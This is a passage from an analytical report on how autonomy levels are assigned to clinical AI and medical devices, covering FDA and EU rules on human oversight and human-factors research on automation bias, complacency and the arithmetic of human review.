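| Festor and colleagues, 0 to 4 | 3 for the decision to refer, 1 for the decision to treat | The software settles who needs a referral, but only informs treatment |
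| Lyell and colleagues, three classes | Autonomous decision, the top class | The practice can act without interpreting the photographs |
| AMA, three categories | Autonomous, probably Level I of III | The software reaches the conclusion, but a clinician has to act on it |
| PHTI, 1 to 4 | None | It prescribes nothing |
| Shujaat, 0 to 5 | 2 or 5 | The answer depends on whether issuing a result counts as a clinical action |
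| Zhu and colleagues, 1 to 3 | Between 2 and 3 | No clinician reviews the result, but the software does not run the whole workflow |

Most of the disagreement comes from different views of where the task ends. If the task is to detect retinopathy, the software does all of it after somebody takes the photographs. According to Macquarie University's summary of the study by Lyell and colleagues, general practitioners can refer patients without interpreting retinal photographs themselves. But if the task is to save the patient's sight, the software does only one early step and an ophthalmologist does the rest.

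*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Wellnhofer, 2022) reports that two American radiology societies argue against using the screener as a model for their own field. They argue that it only refers patients to an ophthalmologist and recommends no treatment, while a wrong answer from autonomous radiology software could do far more damage. The objection is fair for positive results, since a specialist examines the patient next, but it is weaker for negative results, because a patient with missed disease goes home without that examination.

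The top level means opposite things on different scales. Bitterman and colleagues define a Level 5 system as one with no limits on where it works, while Shujaat reserves Level 5 for a system confined to a very narrow setting, such as a remote screening unit. Wellnhofer uses the same criteria as Bitterman and colleagues but places the retinopathy screener at the most advanced level, full automation, although it is too narrow to qualify under those criteria.

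Comparing documents can show that the scales are inconsistent and that a level means little unless the reader knows which scale it came from. It cannot show how often two trained reviewers using the same scale would disagree, or whether any scale makes care safer. To measure agreement, researchers would need to give reviewers the same set of products, as Shujaat recommends for the dental scale. To test safety, they would need to compare missed diagnoses or injuries between hospitals that set their oversight by level and hospitals that do not, and none of these authors reports such a comparison.

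### The case for levels

Shared categories are useful even if the boundaries between them are imperfect. In 2021, only one billing code in the AMA's set described a service as AI. The AMA says its panel has since accepted 43 codes under the taxonomy, in fields including cardiology, cancer and insulin dosing. An insurer that sees "autonomous" in a code knows that no physician interpreted the image, so it has no reason to also pay for a physician's interpretation. The growth in codes shows that companies and payers find the categories usable, but not whether the categories protect patients.

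Levels also let a hospital or regulator match its scrutiny to a system's autonomy. Bitterman and colleagues argued that classifying systems only as assistive or autonomous hides differences that matter in clinical use. PHTI suggests that a retrospective review of past recommendations may be enough for an assistive tool, while a tool that starts treatment on its own may need monitoring in live use, with explicit limits on harm. Requiring such monitoring for every tool would delay useful software that does little more than display a graph.

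Liability is a further reason. Bitterman and colleagues hold the clinician liable for the decision if software only advises, and they cite the AMA's recommendation that developers be liable for errors by autonomous systems. At Level 3, they think liability should depend on whether the software caused the error or the clinician did after taking over. This principle is sensible, but courts might find it hard to apply. If a doctor takes over an infusion pump that has been masking a patient's blood loss, a slow response may be her error, but the masking left her very little time to understand the problem.

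The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that involve no human. Whether the right applies depends on the degree of automation, so *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* distinguishes AI that assists a medical decision, AI that makes the decision but asks for human input in certain cases, and full automation.

### The case against a single number

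Like a car, a medical product can combine features at different levels. In Shujaat's example, an implant system outlines the anatomy on a scan and waits for the dentist to confirm it, which is Level 2. A robot then guides the drill along the approved path, which is Level 3. The dentist needs to check the outline carefully before drilling starts and be able to stop the robot during drilling. If the vendor describes the whole product as Level 3, the buyer may plan for the dentist to supervise the robot but overlook the need to check the outline.

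A level can also change when the product moves to another ward. Festor and colleagues argue that a level holds only for a particular task and environment. They put automated dosing of an anaesthetic at Level 2 because an anaesthetist watches throughout and can take over. If a hospital used the same device overnight on a ward where one nurse looked after ten patients, nobody would be watching continuously, so the device would in practice be at Level 3.

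Two systems at the same level may differ greatly in how easily a clinician can check them. Festor and colleagues put software that detects strokes on brain scans at Level 1, and a doctor who doubts its result can look at the scan. Festor and colleagues are also developing the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It used reinforcement learning, a method of searching for the sequence of decisions with the best long-term result, to learn its strategy from records of past treatment.

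Even if this system only gave advice, and so stayed at Level 1, a doctor would struggle to tell good advice from bad, because experts have no agreed standard for treating sepsis. Extra fluid may improve blood pressure within minutes but harm the kidneys days later, and the final outcome may not be known for weeks. The developers also can't let the software experiment on patients to find out what works.

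Like autonomy levels based on the manufacturer's intentions, European device law relies on intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the law uses it to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives it, although the software's actual influence depends on how clinicians use it. If a radiologist accepts every mark made by a tool labelled as advisory, the tool is driving her decisions.

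Numbered levels also encourage people to treat the highest level as the goal. SAE International tried to prevent this by describing its levels as unranked labels, and Shujaat warns that more autonomy is not inherently better. But PHTI writes that realising the full value of AI "requires progress toward Level 3" and Level 4. PHTI is responding to a serious problem, as only about one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control, and for many patients the alternative to software may be no treatment.

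PHTI offers weaker evidence for moving to higher levels of autonomy. It says that evidence is building for Levels 3 and 4, and cites randomised trials in which Level 1 and 2 tools supported safe treatment and better blood-pressure control. But a clinician still made or approved the decisions in those trials, so they cannot show what would have happened to patients if no clinician had been there to stop bad recommendations.

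### Grading functions separately and granting autonomy on evidence

In 2000, before any of the medical scales existed, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed an alternative. They divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The next table applies their division to the retinopathy screener and the infusion pump.

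| Function | Retinopathy screener | Automatic infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Staff take the photographs | Pump reads the blood pressure |
| Analysing it | Software | Pump |
| Selecting a decision | Software selects referral or no referral | Pump selects the dose |
| Carrying out the action | Practice refers the patient | Pump delivers the drug |

Eye screening and the pump might both be at Level 3 on a scale such as that of Festor and colleagues. The profile makes it easier to see where a human could catch a mistake. In screening, practice staff could notice that a photograph is blurred, or that a patient with a negative result complains of failing sight. Nobody handles the pump's information or drug between doses, so a mistake can reach the patient before anyone can see it.

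An international technical report on medical electrical equipment uses a similar division. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report grades how far a system generates options, selects one, executes it and monitors it. Listing monitoring separately helps a hospital ask who is watching, even if the machine does everything else. The drawback of both approaches is that four grades for every function of every product take longer to assign and do not fit easily into a billing code or a board report.

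Other proposals would adjust a system's autonomy according to its performance. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes granting autonomy in stages. The system first monitors and raises alerts. Once it has proved reliable, it may make recommendations that a human reviews, and after convincing evidence of safe behaviour it may act directly in a few defined uses under continued supervision. All three authors have ties to the company healthPrecision, and the proposal is still untested. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, would grant autonomy separately for each type of task and withdraw it if outcomes worsen, but they have not tried this in live care.

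At least one manufacturer has described a similar sequence for a real product. Wellnhofer quotes the maker of ChestLink, software that reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. At each new site, the company first runs the software on old images to find out which ones it could safely handle. Radiologists and the company's own medical staff then check the software's reports on new patients. The software reports alone only after this check.

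Staged autonomy requires the hospital to produce local evidence before it reduces supervision, and none of the numbered scales does. The value of that evidence depends on the reviewers. Zabolotnii and colleagues would count the results of human review towards a system's promotion. A low correction rate would presumably count in the system's favour, but it is as ambiguous as a low override rate. To interpret it, the hospital would need someone who had not seen the software's answer to check a sample of the approved reports again.

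## What regulators examine when a device is automated

The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals not to rely on its levels alone. In a note in its 2026 guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that the levels are not equivalent to the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to evaluate the safety of automated medical devices. According to the council, the FDA looks at the effects of automation on the user: automation bias, complacency, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation. For any AI device under FDA oversight, the council advises hospitals to read the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, and to look for:

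- the conditions under which the manufacturer validated the device
- the device's fallback modes, and what the user should do when it leaves automated operation
- the user's responsibilities during automated operation and when the device changes mode
- the training that users need to operate the automated functions safely

The council calls this information a "more clinically grounded basis" for decisions than the level alone. The advice is easy to miss because it appears at the end of the appendix before the one that defines the levels. The intake form has no fields for validated conditions, the user's duties or training.

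### Where the four hazards come from

The definitions in the council's note closely match those in the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), though the note does not name an FDA document. A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and automatically adjusts a treatment in response. Examples include insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose, ventilators that respond to oxygen levels and infusion pumps that respond to blood pressure. The FDA held a workshop on such devices in 2015 and published a draft of the guidance in 2021. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the final version has more examples of devices and risks, as manufacturers had requested.

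This guidance covers closed-loop devices that deliver treatment, so it does not apply to software that marks nodules on a chest X-ray. The council describes its four hazards more broadly, as the focus of the FDA's evaluation of AI-enabled and automated devices in general. The FDA says it does not intend the guidance to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it invites manufacturers to discuss machine-learning designs with the agency. It does recommend that they describe the model, its training, and how well the data represent the intended patients.

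The guidance is also not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. A hospital therefore can't assume that the maker of an FDA-cleared imaging tool has tested radiologists for complacency, and would have to ask.

The FDA uses the idea of a level of automation but doesn't number the levels. It says that the risks of using a device can depend on how much the device does and how much the user is involved, and it tells manufacturers to consider users' attention, memory and skills at each level. The FDA starts the safety analysis with the level of automation, then treats the four hazards unequally.

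| Hazard | FDA definition, in brief | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Giving more belief to automated information without verifying it | Test scenarios and surveys that capture it; practice sessions in which trainees experience it |
| Complacency | Monitoring the technology less often or less carefully because errors seem unlikely | The same tests and practice sessions |
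| Loss of situational awareness | Reduced awareness of the patient or the technology because a device makes and carries out decisions | Displays of the patient's state, the operating mode and the treatment delivered; practice sessions |
| Skill degradation | Reduced ability to decide and act because automation consistently makes the choices | Consideration in the risk analysis |

The FDA defines skill degradation and lists it as a hazard, but describes no separate test for it. The agency's advice on training mentions the other three hazards but not this one. One likely reason for the missing test is that manufacturers test users before the device goes on sale, when they have had no chance to lose a skill through disuse. Only a later test of their unaided performance could detect the loss.

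### A closed-loop anaesthetic, step by step

A hypothetical device keeps a patient unconscious during surgery. Electrodes on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity (the EEG), software estimates the depth of anaesthesia, and a pump adjusts the flow of a hypnotic, the drug that causes unconsciousness. The device would be at Level 3 on the council's scale because it acts within a bounded context while an anaesthetist supervises. The FDA uses automated anaesthesia for many of its examples, which indicate what a manufacturer would include in its submission.

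The manufacturer first lists every automated mode, the phases of anaesthesia the device controls (putting the patient under, keeping them under, waking them up), and whether the anaesthetist or the software chooses the target depth. It then analyses hazards that come from the patient, the device and the user.

Patients differ in their sensitivity to the drug, and a patient's sensitivity can change during an operation. The FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare the device with ordinary care, in which an anaesthetist assesses the whole patient. The software may follow only one signal, such as the EEG. Because anaesthetic drugs can also lower blood pressure, software that doesn't measure it could hold the EEG exactly on target while the patient's blood pressure falls to a dangerous level.

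Faults in the device can have similar effects. The electric current surgeons use to seal blood vessels can disturb the EEG. If the disturbance made an unconscious patient appear to be waking, the software would give her more anesthetic than she needed. The manufacturer should also examine delays in the sensor, the accuracy of the pump, and what happens when the pump reaches its maximum rate.

To assess hazards that come from the user, the manufacturer goes through the device's operation step by step and works out what harm a mistake or foreseeable misuse could cause at each point. It considers who will operate the device, what training they have and how closely they will watch the patient. The FDA warns that automation can change the user's role from active to passive, and that users who trust it too much may not recognise when they need to intervene.

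This analysis identifies the critical tasks, where a mistake or an omission could cause serious harm. The FDA's 2016 general guidance on human factors explains how manufacturers should test these tasks, and the agency refers manufacturers of closed-loop devices to it. For the anaesthetic, critical tasks would include setting the target depth, noticing a loose electrode and taking over the pump. Supervision is harder to treat as a task because it has no clear beginning or end, so an anaesthetist who looks away from the screen for a minute has not failed at any particular step.

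#### Testing the user

Human-factors validation is the final test of whether representative users can operate a device safely, and manufacturers usually do it under simulated conditions. For a closed-loop device, they can connect the real pump and software to a computer model of a patient. The drug the pump delivers changes the simulated EEG, and the device responds to that EEG. The tester can then detach an electrode, or make the simulated patient unusually sensitive to the drug, and observe what the anaesthetist does. Participants should receive the same training as real users.

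The FDA doubts that simulation will always be enough, because users' mistakes with automation may be hard to predict until they operate the device in realistic conditions. It therefore advises manufacturers to consider testing during actual use and, in any clinical study, to record how users respond to faults. Complacency, for example, may be hard to predict from a one-hour simulation, because participants expect something to go wrong, whereas an anaesthetist who has used the device for six months without trouble does not.

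If the labelling tells the user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. The FDA is therefore asking for evidence that the supervisor will intervene when needed, which the definition of Level 3 assumes.

The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test, and the closed-loop guidance sets neither a number of participants nor a pass mark. Suppose 15 anaesthetists take part and all of them take over correctly. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^15, which is about 21% when *p* is 10% and about 5% when *p* is 18%. A perfect result from 15 people would therefore be strong evidence that fewer than one user in four would fail to take over correctly, but it could easily occur even if one in ten would fail.

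#### Handing over to the anaesthetist

Suppose an electrode comes off during the operation. The device can no longer measure the depth of anaesthesia, so it enters a fallback mode, the state it switches to when it detects a fault. In the FDA's example, the pump continues at a predetermined rate and the device alerts the user. A fallback mode may only give the user time to decide what to do.

When the device changes mode, the screen should show the anaesthetist why, how much of the drug the patient has received, the patient's recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. Designers should allow for her reaction time and make sure that she can reach the controls she needs. If she gives some of the drug by hand and later restarts the automation, the device should prompt her to enter that dose. Otherwise the software would leave it out of its calculations, and the total could exceed a safe limit.

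Fallback modes work only for faults that the device can detect. The FDA also warns that a device can hide a patient's deterioration, as the infusion pump in the earlier example hid a patient's bleeding. Without a closed-loop device, an alarm on the monitor or the repeated need to raise the dose might have alerted staff. The FDA recommends that devices display current and past treatment, with alarms where necessary, and warn the user when the device nears its limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected. For the bleeding patient, a warning at the maximum rate would have come late, but a graph of the dose would have shown the problem hours earlier if someone had looked at it.

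#### What ends up in the labelling

This work produces the information that the council tells hospitals to look for. The labelling should describe the patients, settings, other treatments and length of use for which the manufacturer validated the device, as well as each fallback mode and how the user is expected to respond. It should also list what the device does not do. If the manufacturer had studied the anaesthetic only in operations of up to four hours, a hospital could see from the labelling that a ten-hour operation was outside the validated conditions, whereas the council's Level 3 would be the same for both.

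The manufacturer also submits a training plan, which should show that users are competent after completing it. The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias and automation failures during practice. For example, an instructor might let the device run smoothly for an hour and then introduce a fault that triggers no alarm. The device should also log mode changes and clinicians' interventions so that investigators can review them after an incident.

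The FDA relies on IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for closed-loop controllers, for many of the technical details. The standard covers fallback modes, alarms, data logging and instructions for use. The IEC addresses how to grade autonomy in a separate document, the technical report mentioned in the previous section.

### When decision-support software counts as a device

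The FDA can recommend these tests only for products that are legally medical devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
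2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

These criteria concern the software's data, its user and the kind of help it gives. The FDA considers the level of automation when it applies the fourth criterion, but no particular autonomy level makes software a device or exempts it. The next table shows how one piece of software can count as a device while another at the same level does not. The placements on the council's scale are illustrative, and the examples come from the FDA, except for the X-ray tool and the blood-pressure software.

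| Software | Council level | Status under the 2026 guidance | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist | 2 | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Lists treatment options for kidney failure from practice guidelines | 1 | Not a device | Meets all four criteria if the clinician can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | 1 | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | Gives a single recommendation, when only one is clinically appropriate |
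| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke | 1 | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | Gives a single output, but without urgency |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | 1 | Device | Supports an urgent decision |
| Tells a patient to change her blood-pressure dose | 3 | Device | Advises a patient, not a professional |

The type of data can also determine whether software is regulated as a device. Software that uses a single laboratory blood glucose result can be exempt because the result is medical information, but software that analyses the pattern from a continuous glucose monitor is a device. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between single results and patterns. Software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can avoid device requirements, but not if it also analyses the image.

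### Automation bias in the 2022 and 2026 versions

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The revision changed the legal role of automation bias.

In its earlier guidance, from 2022, the FDA used automation bias to interpret the criterion on recommendations (*FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, as copied by the consultancy Innolitics). It argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a recommendation without considering other information when they see one specific answer instead of a list of options. Software that gave a single diagnosis, a treatment plan or a risk score therefore counted as a device, because it directed clinicians instead of supporting them. Software for urgent decisions also counted as a device. The law firm Goodwin (2022) called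 this a significant expansion of the agency's interpretation.

In 2026, the FDA kept its definition of automation bias and its statement that the bias can lead to errors of commission and omission. It moved the discussion to the criterion on independent review and dropped the argument about single answers. It kept the argument about time pressure, for which it cites a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings from an aerospace conference. Software that gives a specific output still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A score for the long-term risk of heart disease, which would have been a device in 2022, can now reach clinicians without FDA review.

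Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) raised a reasonable legal objection to the 2022 approach, arguing that Congress had exempted software that provides recommendations, without excluding specific recommendations, and could not have regarded automation bias as disqualifying. The criterion on independent review is a better legal basis for the concern, because Congress wrote there that the clinician should not rely primarily on the software. But the legal argument does not affect how clinicians behave, so if a single answer encouraged them to stop looking for alternatives in 2022, it presumably still does.

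The new exception is also hard to apply because, as National Law Review points out, the FDA does not say how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one. When software recommends a single antibiotic, there may be no good alternative, or another drug may be better, and the clinician can find out only by checking. The FDA expects a professional to review such outputs and relies on that review, but automation bias weakens it.

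The treatment of urgent decisions changed less. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to them is the same, although the limit is now part of the criterion on independent review. It also notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision is "time critical". In the guidance's examples, a prediction for the next 24 hours is urgent and one for 90 days after a lung transplant is not, but it is unclear whether a tool that predicts deterioration over the next three days would count as urgent.

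### What a hospital has when there was no device review

For software to meet the exemption's criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that the developer identify the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, the general method behind it, and the results of validation studies. The software should also show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the logic or methods. It now accepts a summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user, and warns against giving the user too much information.

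A hospital can use this material to judge whether the software suits its patients, but not whether clinicians will notice a wrong recommendation. The criterion concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so a developer could meet it with a clear explanation that nobody opens. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test usability.

Exempt software has to leave the decision to a professional, which places it low on the council's scale, at Level 1 or 2. Safety then depends on the professional catching the software's errors, but no regulator examines whether that happens. For the antibiotic tool, a hospital might have only a low autonomy level, a description of the method and a validation study of the software by itself. The hospital would have to require the vendor to supply evidence about users or produce its own.

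### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the FDA's guidance. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias by name, requiring that they be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

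Article 14 applies to high-risk systems that only give advice as well as to those that act, so it would reach some problems that the FDA's closed-loop guidance does not. But it requires the provider to make it possible for users to be aware of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than showing that they catch errors. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong mark. Article 14 doesn't mention skill loss.

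### Two devices at Level 3

The closed-loop anaesthetic and the software that files normal chest X-ray reports are both Level 3 on the council's scale, but their supervisors can fail in quite different ways.

The anaesthetist is in the room with one patient, and harm can follow within minutes. When an electrode comes off, the device sounds an alarm and hands control to her. She then needs to know how much drug it has given and how the patient's blood pressure has changed. The main hazard is loss of situational awareness, and the manufacturer can test for it by detaching the electrode in a simulation and timing her response.

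The radiologist may have hundreds of patients on her list and no alarm to respond to. If the software misses a small collapsed lung, it detects no fault, so it doesn't enter a fallback mode or hand the case over to her. Her main hazard is complacency, which a single afternoon in a simulator would probably not produce. To test for it, the hospital would have to insert images of known collapsed lungs into the list of normal reports over several weeks of routine work, with safeguards so that no real patient was affected, and record how many she found and how long she took.

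## What research on automation predicts about supervision

Psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise machines in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits for decades before hospitals began to buy clinical AI. Their work gives reason to expect problems for both the anaesthetist who waits for an alarm and the radiologist with a list of normal reports. Simple arithmetic also shows that a human who checks a very accurate system can make its results worse.

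### What automation leaves to the human

The classic argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process industries where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operators, who have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. The operators are therefore left with the hard part of the job and get less practice at it.

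Bainbridge argued that an operator's skill at controlling a process fades with disuse, so an expert who has only been monitoring a plant may handle it like a beginner. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. An operator who monitors an automated plant takes over only when something is already wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

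People recall best the knowledge they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills, a problem known as never-skilling.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. According to Bainbridge, those who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An anaesthetist who takes over when an electrode comes off has no time to prepare like this.

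Bainbridge thought that even monitoring, which looks easier than taking over, was often beyond human ability. Citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. A hospital that planted wrong AI outputs in a radiologist's list would risk the same loss of trust.

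Bainbridge's most serious objection concerns systems that companies install because the systems make better decisions than people do. An operator cannot check such decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for much clinical AI, because a radiologist who doubts a mark made by the software can look at the image. It fits the sepsis software described earlier much better, because doctors have no agreed standard for checking its doses.

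Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. Her paper is mostly an argument, with a few studies in support, and it does not measure how fast skills decay.

### Slow takeovers and divided attention

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested one part of this account by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist, and then making the system fail. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

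Endsley and Kiris considered several possible reasons why operators understand a situation less well when a task is automated, including lost skills, poor vigilance and changes in the feedback operators receive. Their results pointed to a shift from active to passive processing. People who work out a decision themselves understand the situation better than people who read the answer. The loss of understanding also depended on how much control the operator kept. If this holds in medicine, helping to choose the dose would benefit a doctor more than a better infusion pump display.

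Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, classed supervisory control and monitoring as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. By this definition, a radiologist who supervises the software is out of the loop, although the Health Sector Coordinating Council would describe her as "on the loop". Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

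In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed a single model based on attention to explain both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

On this view, complacency results more from how people divide their attention than from a flaw of character. A radiologist who supervises the list of normal reports while reading CT scans will give most of her attention to the scans, because nobody else is reading them. Telling her to be careful would not give her more time. But if she had nothing to do except watch the list, she would face the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described.

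The evidence from driving is less clear-cut than the theory. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation on.

### What 18 experiments found together

Experiments of this kind are small, so in 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it also took on later functions in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

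Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by how automated they were and by outcome, counting statistically indistinguishable results as ties. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
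|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while it worked and worsened performance when it failed. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The correlation between more automation and better performance while it worked is the best supported. The correlation for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one for situational awareness narrowly met it. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, situational awareness rose with automation.

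The correlations measure how consistently outcomes changed with automation, but not by how much, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate how many more nodules its radiologists would miss. Onnasch and colleagues also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of low situational awareness, so their figure for situational awareness mixes two of the four hazards.

Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper trade-off in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that if takeover is a serious concern, humans should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. But judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and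 the same Berlin group ran both. The −0.90 is therefore weak support for a rule, though it is a good reason to study the boundary between analysing information and selecting actions further.

### The challenge from a nuclear control room

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data could be used to predict performance in complex systems. They argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should study complex workplaces directly and draw principles from what they find.

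*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, using software that automated the procedures to different degrees. Situational awareness rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

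Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result. Their main objection is that the study did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives wrong instructions. In the study, a valve in the plant stuck while the software guiding the crews kept working, and working software could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

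They also objected to the measure of situational awareness, which relied on operators' judgments of how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect on failures. The crews' ratings of their own experience did follow the predicted pattern.

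The objection about the valve is convincing, and the same distinction applies in clinical care. A patient who bleeds while the infusion pump works correctly is like the stuck valve, whereas software that misses a collapsed lung is like a program that suggests the wrong step. The nuclear study gives some reason to hope that automation helps experts with problems like the bleed, at least when it doesn't hide the signs, but a hospital can learn little from it about problems caused by the software's own errors. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they call its relevance to such settings an open issue.

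### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a radiologist reviews every output of an X-ray system. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The errors that remain are the ones she fails to correct plus the ones she introduces:

combined error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The next table applies the formula to 10,000 X-rays. The rates are illustrative, not measurements.

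| | *e* = 5%, *c* = 40%, *w* = 2% | *e* = 1%, *c* = 20%, *w* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 500 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 200 | 20 |
| Errors she leaves | 300 | 80 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly overrides | 190 | 99 |
| Combined errors | 490 (4.9%) | 179 (about 1.8%) |

In the first case, she corrects 200 errors and introduces 190, so reviewing all 10,000 images prevents only ten errors. In the second, she wrongly overrides only one correct output in a hundred, but there are so many more correct outputs than wrong ones that the combined error is almost twice that of the software alone.

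Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which can be rearranged as:

*c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

When the software is wrong 5% of the time, the radiologist reduces errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely. So a checker who reduces errors with one version of the software can add them after an upgrade makes it more accurate. If the radiologist in the first case kept the same habits with the 1% software, their combined error rate would be about 2.6%.

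Bainbridge's account suggests that the radiologist's habits would change, because errors become harder to notice as they become rarer, so the second case assumes a lower *c*. Complacency would also lower *w*, since someone who barely looks rarely disagrees. If she approves everything, *c* and *w* are both zero, and the combined error equals that of the software. Her review then adds no errors but catches none, even though the hospital relies on it as a safeguard.

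If the radiologist would misread 8% of the images without the software, a combined error of 4.9% is still a large improvement. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the software rather than her review.

The formula assumes that each output is either right or wrong and that someone can tell which, which is doubtful for borderline cells in bone marrow. It counts an error as corrected only if her replacement is right. It also treats *c* and *w* as fixed averages. The images that the software gets wrong may also be the ones she finds hard, so a test with obvious planted errors would overestimate *c*. The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload.

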